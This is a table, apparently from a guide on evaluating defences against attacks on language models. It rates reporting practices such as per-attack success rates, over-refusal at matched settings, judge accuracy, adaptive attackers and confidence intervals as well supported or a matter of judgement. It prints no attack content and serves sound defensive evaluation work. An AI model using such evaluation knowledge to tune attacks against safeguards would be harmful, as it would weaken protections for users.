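| The success rate for each attack, with the average and the best-of-suite rate | Well supported |
| The same requests, number of tries and scoring rule for every defence, with an undefended baseline | Well supported |
| Over-refusal at the same setting as attack success, as a total and as an increase | Well supported |
| Success rates at over-refusal budgets chosen in advance | Well supported; the size of the budgets is judgement |
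| Over-refusal on both everyday and borderline harmless requests | Well supported; how to weight the two is judgement |
| Wilson or Bayesian intervals, paired tests and the number of comparisons made | Well supported |
| At least three complete runs | Repeating is well supported; the number three is judgement |
| The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each defence and attack, from human labels | Well supported |
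| Corrected success rates beside the raw ones | Judgement, because the correction can mislead when judge errors differ |
| Whether each defence faced an attack adapted to it, and what the attacker knew | Well supported |
| Results on requests that played no part in designing the defence | Well supported |
| Everything the defence reads, and where it would come from in use | Well supported |
| The exact version of the target model and the date of the test | Judgement |
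| Results on one older open model and one current model | Judgement |
| The verdict on every answer | Well supported; how much of the harmful text to release is judgement |
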